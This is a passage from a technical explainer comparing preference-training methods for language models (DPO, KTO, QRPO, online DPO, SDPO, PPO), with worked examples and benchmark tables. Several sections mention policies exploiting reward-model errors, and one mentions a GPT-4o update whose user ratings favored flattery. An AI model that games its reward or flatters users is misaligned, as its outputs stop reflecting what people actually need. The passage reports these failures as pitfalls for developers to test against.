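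**5. Train the policy as if it were the reward model.** Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$, and write $h_\theta(x,y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for a response's log ratio. The reward model's loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[ \ln \sigma\Big( \beta\, \big[ h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) \big] \Big) \Big].$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probabilities of a pair are as follows:

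| | Reference model | Policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −40 | −38 | 2 |
| Rejected response | −38 | −41 | −3 |

The log ratios differ by 5, so the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.5) = 0.47$. At the start of training, both log ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

The loss would also be 0.47 if the log ratios were −1 and −6. The policy would then be only 37% as likely as the reference model to write the *preferred* response. Both responses would have lost probability to others that nobody has judged. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

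DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it generates no text during training. Its KL penalty applies only indirectly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the penalty holds at the optimum but doesn't restrain the policy on the way there. If all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the gap between the log ratios grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses a squared loss with a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so IPO would not change the gap for the pair in the table.

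### Full rankings

Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett–Luce model gives a probability of $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.49$ for ranking them in that order. Treating the three pairs as independent gives 0.47 and puts 13% of the probability on cycles, which can't occur in a ranking. With three responses, the choice between the two makes little practical difference. DPO can also use the Plackett–Luce model, because the normalizing term is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels from each fraction.

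Splitting rankings into anonymous pairs loses information about how people differ. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that the types of labeler in a dataset can be identified from rankings of three or more responses, but not from pairs alone. A developer who wants to model disagreement should therefore keep the rankings whole.

### Numerical ratings

A comparison of two responses doesn't show whether both were good or both were poor, but ratings can. Viano and colleagues argue that a model should imitate both responses if they are good and avoid both if they are poor, but DPO treats the two cases alike.

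Ratings also measure large gaps better than comparisons do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose a response that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time, and one that is 10 points better 99.995% of the time. It would take many comparisons to tell these gaps apart, but two accurate ratings could do it. This is the intuition behind a theoretical result in the same paper. The known guarantees for methods that use only comparisons get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows, but with accurate ratings added, they get only polynomially worse.

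Their first method, RDPO, subtracts the rating gap inside the DPO loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\left( \beta\, \Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, \Delta_{\text{rating}} \right),$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between the two log ratios and $\Delta_{\text{rating}}$ is the difference between the ratings. A smaller $\beta_1$ puts more trust in the ratings. Take the pair from the DPO example, with $\Delta_\theta = 5$ and both $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ at 0.1. If the responses have equal ratings, the loss is 0.47, as before. If the preferred one has a rating 2 points higher, the loss is 1.70, and the pair pulls on the policy about twice as hard.

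The second method, ML-RDPO, adds a separate term to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\, \Delta_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_{\text{rating}} - \beta\, \Delta_\theta)^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ is the assumed variance of the rating gaps. The new term pulls $\beta \Delta_\theta$ toward the observed gap. A pair without ratings simply omits it, so this method can use a partly rated dataset. In a test with Mistral 7B, it did better than DPO even when only half the pairs had ratings.

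Viano and colleagues tested their methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two chat benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. Swapping the ratings within up to 30% of pairs barely affected RDPO at $\beta_1 = 1/10$ but quickly made it worse at $1/40$. The ratings came from GPT-4, which is probably more consistent than a group of people, so the gains might be smaller with human ratings. The researchers also tuned their own methods on one of the three test models while leaving DPO at a standard setting. Both of their methods use only the gap between ratings, so they treat two good responses the same as two bad ones with the same gap.

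Training on the rating of a single response brings back the problem of $Z(x)$, since there is no second score to cancel it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), or QRPO, solves this by replacing the reward with a quantile, the share of the reference model's own responses that score no higher. If there are no ties, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

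With $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200. A response at the 90th percentile then has a target log ratio of $9 - \ln 2{,}200 = 1.3$, and one at the median has a target of −2.7. Training moves the policy toward these targets.

To find the quantiles, a developer has to score several of the reference model's responses to each prompt. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, used ten per prompt. QRPO therefore suits a team with a reward model or AI judge better than one with isolated human ratings. A team with isolated ratings could instead train a reward model to predict them by regression, then use PPO.

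Developers often convert ratings into simpler data. They can keep only the top-rated responses and use them as demonstrations, as OpenAI did to train text-davinci-002, but this discards the information in the low ratings. They can also convert ratings into pairwise comparisons, which discards the size of the difference between the two ratings.

### Single responses marked good or bad

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one response, so it doesn't provide the pair of preferred and rejected responses that DPO needs. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from such marks. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

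With $h_\theta(x,y)$ again as a response's log ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda_D$ applies to good examples and $\lambda_U$ to bad ones, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to the current example. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It takes the place of the second response in DPO.

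Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, both weights are 1, and a good response has a log ratio of 10. If $z_0$ is 4, the loss is $1 - \sigma(0.6) = 0.35$. If the policy instead moved all its responses equally far from the reference model, $z_0$ would also be 10 and the loss would be 0.5, the same as at the start of training. To reduce the loss, the policy has to favor good responses over what it usually writes.

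Measuring $z_0$ exactly would require generating text during training. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. The original pairs would give an unrepresentative estimate because people marked those responses for being unusually good or bad.

KTO and DPO also differ in how they weight examples whose labels strongly conflict with the policy. DPO gives such a pair almost its full weight, while KTO gives such an example almost none. KTO's low weighting helps when the label is a mistake, but it may also keep the policy from learning difficult examples whose labels are right.

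### KTO's results against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on preference datasets, splitting each pair into one good and one bad response for KTO. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size when both followed SFT and GPT-4 judged the outputs. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI ratings. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests reasoning, MMLU tests knowledge and HumanEval tests programming.

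| | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to thumbs data because the researchers removed all the pairs by keeping only one response to each prompt. KTO still scored 10 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, despite training on half as many responses.

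Real feedback is often unbalanced, so the researchers also discarded up to 90% of the good examples, leaving ten bad ones for each good one. They compensated by raising $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. They recommend weights that keep $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. They didn't test data with few bad examples, which is what a product collects when its users mostly click thumbs-up.

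DPO may still be the better choice for some paired data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B with DPO and KTO on the same data. Both methods did well on factual accuracy, but DPO did better on safety. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to work better on clean, consistent pairs and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones.

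One argument for KTO in *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* is weaker than it looks. The paper proves that when labelers disagree, the best DPO policy can still favor the response that most people rejected. If 60% of people prefer A to B and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when the reference model is more than $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely to write B as A. PPO's ideal policy would do the same, because the KL penalty causes this, and a smaller $\beta$ would correct it.

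### Prompts without labels

A company usually has far more prompts than human judgments. PPO can train on the prompts without judgments, as in InstructGPT's third step, but ordinary DPO can't because it needs labeled pairs of responses.

Online DPO gets around this by creating the pairs during training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes using it on the successors to the first Apertus models. For each of 242,688 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 12 responses. Another language model rated how helpful each one was, and the policy then trained on the highest- and lowest-rated responses with the DPO loss. Twelve responses form 66 possible pairs, so using only one discards most of the information in the ratings. The paper cites earlier work in which choosing the two extremes beat other ways of forming pairs.

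They also compared training methods, starting each from the same SFT model, on two tests of instruction following. One of the tests, Multi-IF, uses conversations with several turns.

| | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| + offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| + online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| + reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| + both reinforcement learning and online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

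Online DPO did much better than offline DPO, probably in part because it used fresh responses. But the two versions also differed in other ways. The offline pairs came from 24 other models, and a different judge had rated them on four qualities instead of one.

Unlabeled prompts are useful only if the scorer can judge the responses to them. In the last stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues took prompts from public preference datasets, ignored the human labels, and scored new responses with an open reward model. With the fairly complex prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. With 75,815 simpler prompts instead, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

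### Answers a program can check

Rewards computed by a program suit reinforcement learning because the program can score any response the policy writes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses such rewards because every available prompt could be checked, and to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

The prompts have to match the policy's ability, because GRPO learns nothing from problems the policy always or never solves. For one stage, Chang and colleagues had the policy answer each search question eight times. It always solved 31.4% of the questions and never solved 15.5%. They kept only those it had solved one to three times.

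A developer can also turn checked answers into demonstrations by keeping the correct ones, or into DPO pairs by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both methods are simpler, but the data stays fixed while the policy changes.

A checker's main weakness is that it gives no feedback on qualities it doesn't test. After this kind of reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 wrote responses averaging 253 tokens and scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. The preference training that followed raised the average length to 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score to 59.4, while the model's scores for following checkable instructions stayed within a point.

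### Written principles and AI judges

A developer can write down how the model should behave and have another language model apply the rules. In Constitutional AI, which Song describes, a model critiques and revises responses according to written principles to produce preference labels. The developer can use those labels to train a reward model for PPO, or to train the policy directly with DPO. The model that applies the rules can also score new responses during reinforcement learning.

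How the principles are written affects what the policy learns. For instruction following, Chang and colleagues gave each prompt a short list of conditions and rewarded a response only if it met them all. Programs checked some conditions and an AI judge checked the rest. The final responses became shorter when the lists contained only requirements. After optional qualities were added, bringing the lists to about ten items, the policy wrote long, repetitive responses aimed at covering everything.

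Reducing a judge's opinion to a score or a label discards its reasons. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) uses the written criticism itself. In Apertus 1.5, it works like this:

1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A judge reads the answer together with the Apertus charter, a public statement of how the models should behave, and writes advice on improving it.
3. The program adds this advice to the prompt and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer.
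4. Training moves the policy toward these new probabilities when it sees the prompt without the advice.

The advice can lower the probability of one bad phrase and leave the rest of the answer almost unchanged. The stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 32 machines. The policy followed the charter more closely when it wrote its own advice than when a separate judge did, with win rates of 73.2% and 67.4%, but it lost about 3% on mathematics.

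AI judges have their own biases. Song lists preferences for longer answers, for the answer shown first, and for answers from the judge's own family of models. The judges' scores are also noisy, which can affect the choice of algorithm. For the search questions, Rufus-Air's judge compared answers with a known solution and could give partial credit, but it sometimes graded the same answer differently. In a group of 16 attempts with one success, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that success an advantage of 3.75 whether it scored 1.0 or 0.1 points above the rest. Chang and colleagues dropped the division, and accuracy on held-out questions was higher than with it at every matched check.

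### Two published recipes

Apertus 1.5 has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which took slightly different paths.

| Apertus 1.5 stage | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstrations with text, images and audio | SFT |
| 2 | 349,300 prompts with checkable answers | Reinforcement learning |
| 3 (70B only) | 245,898 pairs made from an AI judge's ratings | Offline DPO |
| 4 | 242,688 prompts, with an AI judge rating new responses | Online DPO |
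| 5 (8B only) | 8,354 prompts and a written charter | SDPO |

The larger model needed the offline pairs because online DPO alone made its responses short and brittle. Its SDPO stage was left out after early runs made the model worse at math. The cause was later found to be a mismatch in the tokenizer settings, and SDPO gave a small improvement once this was fixed.

| Rufus-Air stage | Data | Method |
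|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.01 million demonstrations | SFT |
| 2 | 121,161 mathematics, science and puzzle prompts with checkable answers | GSPO |
| 3 | 29,405 programming problems with tests | GSPO |
| 4 | About 27,000 prompts with lists of conditions | GRPO |
| 5–6 | About 6,000 tool and coding tasks with automatic checks | GRPO |
| 7 | About 2,200 search questions with known answers and an AI judge | GRPO without the division |
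| 8 | 75,815 prompts without labels and a reward model | GRPO |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that calculates and clips one probability ratio for the whole response. Neither method needs a value model.

Neither recipe collected new human preferences. In Rufus-Air, the last stage uses human judgments only through a reward model that others had trained, and in Apertus 1.5, AI judges made all the preference labels. This saves a lot of money, but the policies also learn the errors of the reward model and the AI judges.

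Chang and colleagues ordered their stages mainly by how easily the policy could exploit the reward. The learned reward model came last, so the policy had less time to find its errors. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order, with chat and style last. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference training before reinforcement learning, and *What Broke & Why* says that developers often skip preference training when a program can check the answers. None of these sources compares complete pipelines in different orders, so the best order is still a matter of judgment.

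### A team with 50,000 thumbs and no pairs

Suppose a company has logged 40,000 responses with a thumbs-up and 10,000 with a thumbs-down, each to a different prompt. Matching good responses with bad ones at random and using DPO would fail. The two responses in each pair would answer different prompts, so their normalizing terms wouldn't cancel as they do in DPO's derivation.

SFT on the 40,000 good responses would be valid but would not use the complaints. If the current model wrote those responses, SFT would also mostly train it to do what it already does.

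KTO is the natural first choice because it uses every record, needs only two networks and generates no text during training. With $\lambda_D = 1$, the rule for unbalanced data gives a $\lambda_U$ between 2.7 and 4. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ as a starting point, and a $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.5 for a model that has already had alignment training. In batches of 32, one pass through the data takes about 1,560 steps, which is few enough for the team to try several settings.

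Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a reward model to predict whether a response will get a thumbs-up, then use RLOO or PPO on the company's unlabeled prompts. If users are harsher about some topics than others, the reward model will learn this bias. RLOO compares responses to the same prompt, so a penalty that applies to the whole topic cancels. But both RLOO and PPO will also push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, which KTO avoids because it trains on fixed data.

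Either way, the team should test the result on something other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed that such ratings can favor flattery, and an A/B test based on the same ratings won't detect it. Five hundred blind comparisons between the old and new models would measure the win rate to within about 4 percentage points, but the team would also need separate tests for flattery and factual errors. If KTO helps, the team could spend its next labeling budget comparing pairs of the new model's responses to the prompts that drew complaints, which would provide data for DPO or an ordinary reward model.

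### Methods by type of data

The third column lists the networks used during policy training. Reinforcement learning also needs a reference model if it includes a KL penalty, and PPO adds a value model.

| Data | Usable methods | Networks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SFT | Policy | Copying careless examples |
| Comparisons | DPO, IPO | Policy, reference | Probability moves to responses nobody judged |
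| Comparisons | Reward model, then PPO or RLOO | Policy, reward | Overoptimization |
| Full rankings | Any comparison method, or a Plackett–Luce loss | As for comparisons | Treating linked pairs as independent evidence |
| Ratings of paired responses | RDPO, ML-RDPO | Policy, reference | Too much trust in inconsistent ratings |
| Ratings of single responses | QRPO, or a regression reward model and PPO | Policy, with a reference model for QRPO or a reward model for PPO | Errors in the scorer |
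| Good or bad marks | KTO | Policy, reference | Learning to please whoever clicks |
| Unlabeled prompts | PPO, RLOO, GRPO, online DPO | Policy, reward model or AI judge, and a reference for online DPO | Prompts the scorer can't judge |
| Checkable answers | PPO, RLOO, GRPO | Policy | Neglect of whatever the check ignores |
| Written principles | AI judge with DPO or reinforcement learning, SDPO | Policy, AI judge, and a reference for DPO | The judge's biases |

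## When does PPO beat training directly on the preference pairs?

PPO and DPO can use the same comparisons, and DPO is derived from the objective that PPO maximizes. PPO's extra steps, which train a reward model and score newly sampled responses, add no human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model can lose information from the comparisons, and that neither the reward model nor sampling can add any. They prove that the two methods reach the same policy if training finds the exact optimum, the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, and the policy can represent the ideal solution.

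In most published comparisons, methods that train on fresh responses have still done better. The proposed explanations differ mainly in which of the three conditions fails.

### A response missing from the data

Xu and colleagues built a small example with no prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. A beat B in the only comparison, and the reference model gives C zero probability.

| | A | B | C |
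|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy writes A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\ln(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. The loss doesn't depend on how the policy divides the remaining probability between A and C, so a policy that writes C 90% of the time and A otherwise has the same loss as one that always writes A. PPO can't produce the first policy, because the KL penalty for writing C is infinite. Xu and colleagues also prove that, given exact optimization, the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

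This result concerns the minimizers of the loss and doesn't establish which one training would find. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would never change C's score, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of A and B, and C's probability would stay at zero. But a language model uses the same weights for every response, so an update meant for A and B also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared.

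A language model also gives every response at least a tiny probability, which weakens PPO's protection. Suppose the reference model writes C 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between A and B. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, PPO's ideal policy would write C as often as A if the reward model scored C only 0.2 points higher than A. PPO is therefore safe only if the reward model's score for C is reasonable.

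Xu and colleagues tested the idea with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that wasn't in the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses that weren't in the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

Something similar happened in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), where a model had to answer in a fixed format. With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO often broke the format, while GRPO kept to it every time, even with no KL penalty. GRPO had an advantage because its reward was −1 for any malformed response, whereas DPO trained only on the pairs, which carried no explicit penalty for breaking the format.

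### Results on dialogue and code

When Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties in the rest. The researchers also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them and DPO trains on the new pairs. PPO's lead was smaller against this version, with GPT-4 preferring its responses 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%.

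The researchers ran a more detailed test on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both responses in a pair were safe, they counted the more helpful one as preferred. Otherwise, they counted the safer one as preferred. The table gives helpfulness relative to a model released with the dataset. The researchers did not use the scoring models in training.

| | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
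|---|---|---|
| SFT on a general dataset | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |

DPO did poorly when its starting model had been trained on different text from the preference data. Fine-tuning that model on responses from the preference dataset helped, as did removing uninformative pairs. But the removed pairs included those with two safe responses, which were the only pairs that rewarded helpfulness, so the policy became safer but less helpful. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but stayed more than four points behind on helpfulness.

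The gap was much larger on programming problems. The APPS columns give the share of the easiest problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

| | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | | | | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
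| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

These results used program tests instead of human preferences. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the same tests labeled the pairs for iterative DPO. The results are evidence that PPO makes better use of a nearly perfect score, but they don't establish that it makes better use of noisy comparisons. Ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset instead of the policy's own attempts, and after one pass the model produced meaningless fragments.

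PPO's lead also depended on model size and tuning. At 7 billion parameters, PPO did no better than SFT. At 34 billion, iterative DPO would easily have beaten the basic PPO the researchers started with.

### The same data on 11 benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more broadly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each dataset. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons as DPO, and took PPO's prompts only from the same dataset. They tested every model on 11 benchmarks. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

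| Training data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

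PPO had a higher average score than training directly on the preference pairs on all five datasets. The overall difference was 0.7 points and statistically significant. The averages for individual skills are less reliable because one dataset often dominates them. All of the safety gain comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote between two chatbots' answers. More than half of the loss in truthfulness comes from Nectar, and PPO was more truthful on UltraFeedback, the best dataset.

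PPO's gain over DPO in coding is more consistent, but much of it comes from DPO lowering the score. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding. DPO lowered this to 43.5 on average, and PPO raised it to 46.4. PPO-trained models were more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain part of their 1.3-point lead in reasoning.

PPO also uses a reward model and unlabeled prompts, which DPO lacks, and both can be varied. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the best policy's score on GSM8K, a school math test, from 53% to 58%, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. With a large reward model and GSM8K's own training prompts, the GSM8K score reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. Adding math and coding prompts to the general mix didn't raise the average.

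PPO offers more ways to change a policy than DPO does, for better or worse. In a repeat with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. (One sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead here, which contradicts the paper's own figures.) But with the added mathematics and coding prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the model it started from.

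### How much the choice of data matters

Ivison and colleagues also used DPO to compare 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. The model averaged 56.8 before this training.

| Dataset | Source | Comparisons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings for each quality | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall ratings | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 |
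| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
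| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart, compared with 0.7 for PPO and DPO. The two Chatbot Arena datasets widen the gap because they cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1, but the range is still 4.8 points without them. Switching from Nectar to UltraFeedback gains more than switching from DPO to PPO. The five datasets in the PPO comparison also ranked in the same order under both methods, so the best choice of data doesn't seem to depend much on the algorithm.

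Synthetic sets, in which language models wrote or judged the responses, took the top three places. The sets also differ in their prompts, responses and size, so this doesn't show that a model's judgment is better than a person's. The two AlpacaFarm sets are more closely matched, and the one labeled by GPT-4 scored only 0.7 points higher than the one labeled by people, with twice as many comparisons.

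How people or models gave their ratings seems to matter more than the number of comparisons. Training on HelpSteer, which has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, worked almost as well as training on HH-RLHF, with a seventeenth of the data. Averaging separate ratings also worked better than using overall ratings for the same UltraFeedback responses. The web datasets were by far the largest but ranked in the middle.

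### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn the worry about unseen responses into a theorem. They assume that the responses in the comparisons come from the reference model. The data has global coverage if there is a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could produce. So no policy may write any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference model does.

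This requirement is extreme for long text. There are about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-235}$ or less. If training could produce a policy that always writes that response, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{235}$.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee, even if its implied rewards are accurate on average for the reference model's responses. Without that coverage, a policy can meet the accuracy condition and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

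Reinforcement learning needs coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the penalty keeps the policy there. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the divergence of the best policy is at most $2R/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With scores between −2 and 2 and a coefficient of 0.05, the limit is 80. OpenAI's final summarization policy had a divergence of 14, well below 80. DPO has no such limit, because its implied reward is a log ratio and can grow without bound.

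The proof assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, which is realistic because developers often clip or normalize them. It also assumes that the optimizer finds the policy with the highest penalized reward. The failure it describes for DPO is a worst case in which the reference model gives some response a probability of exactly zero, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training leads to this failure.

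Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on responses the policy generates during training. This method, HyPO, needs no reward model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, it lowered the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. In the REBEL experiments, whose setup Song and colleagues mostly followed, PPO's win rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 51.7% with the smaller one. On those figures, controlling the divergence closes about a quarter of the gap between DPO and PPO for the larger model and nearly half for the smaller one.

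### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues looked for a cause that would remain after removing such differences in the penalty. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training to keep the optimizer the same. The offline policy trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The online policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the policy then trained on the top and bottom ones.

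The online policies won clearly more often than the offline ones when GPT-4o was the judge, even after the same number of gradient steps. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons. Clipping and a value model can't explain the gap, because the experiments didn't use PPO.

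Their explanation is a generation–verification gap, which means that for some tasks it is simpler to recognize a good answer than to produce one. In their example of a maze, a model that judges routes only has to learn that a good one reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that produces routes has to know the right direction in every square. If the reward model learns a simple rule from the comparisons, reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

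DPO trains a reward function, but it must express that function through the probability of every token. After each token, the policy must in effect predict how well the response could still turn out. When Swamy and colleagues had models score summaries through their token probabilities, the models predicted held-out comparisons less accurately than ordinary reward models with the same starting point and data.

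If the hypothesis is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, with summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In another, with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, as the reward, it brought no improvement.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the comparisons cover them better, and coverage theory would therefore also predict a smaller gap. ROUGE-L depends on a human-written summary that the reward model doesn't see, so the reward model may have been poor. The researchers found evidence against several alternatives. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimization easier. All this evidence comes from summarization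 with fairly small models.

The explanation also relies on networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. With unlimited comparisons, this advantage should disappear.

### Which model is too limited

The same argument can favor DPO if the reward model is the weaker of the two networks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the best policy each method could find with unlimited data and perfect optimization, as measured by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

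| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the ideal policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy network can't | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win |

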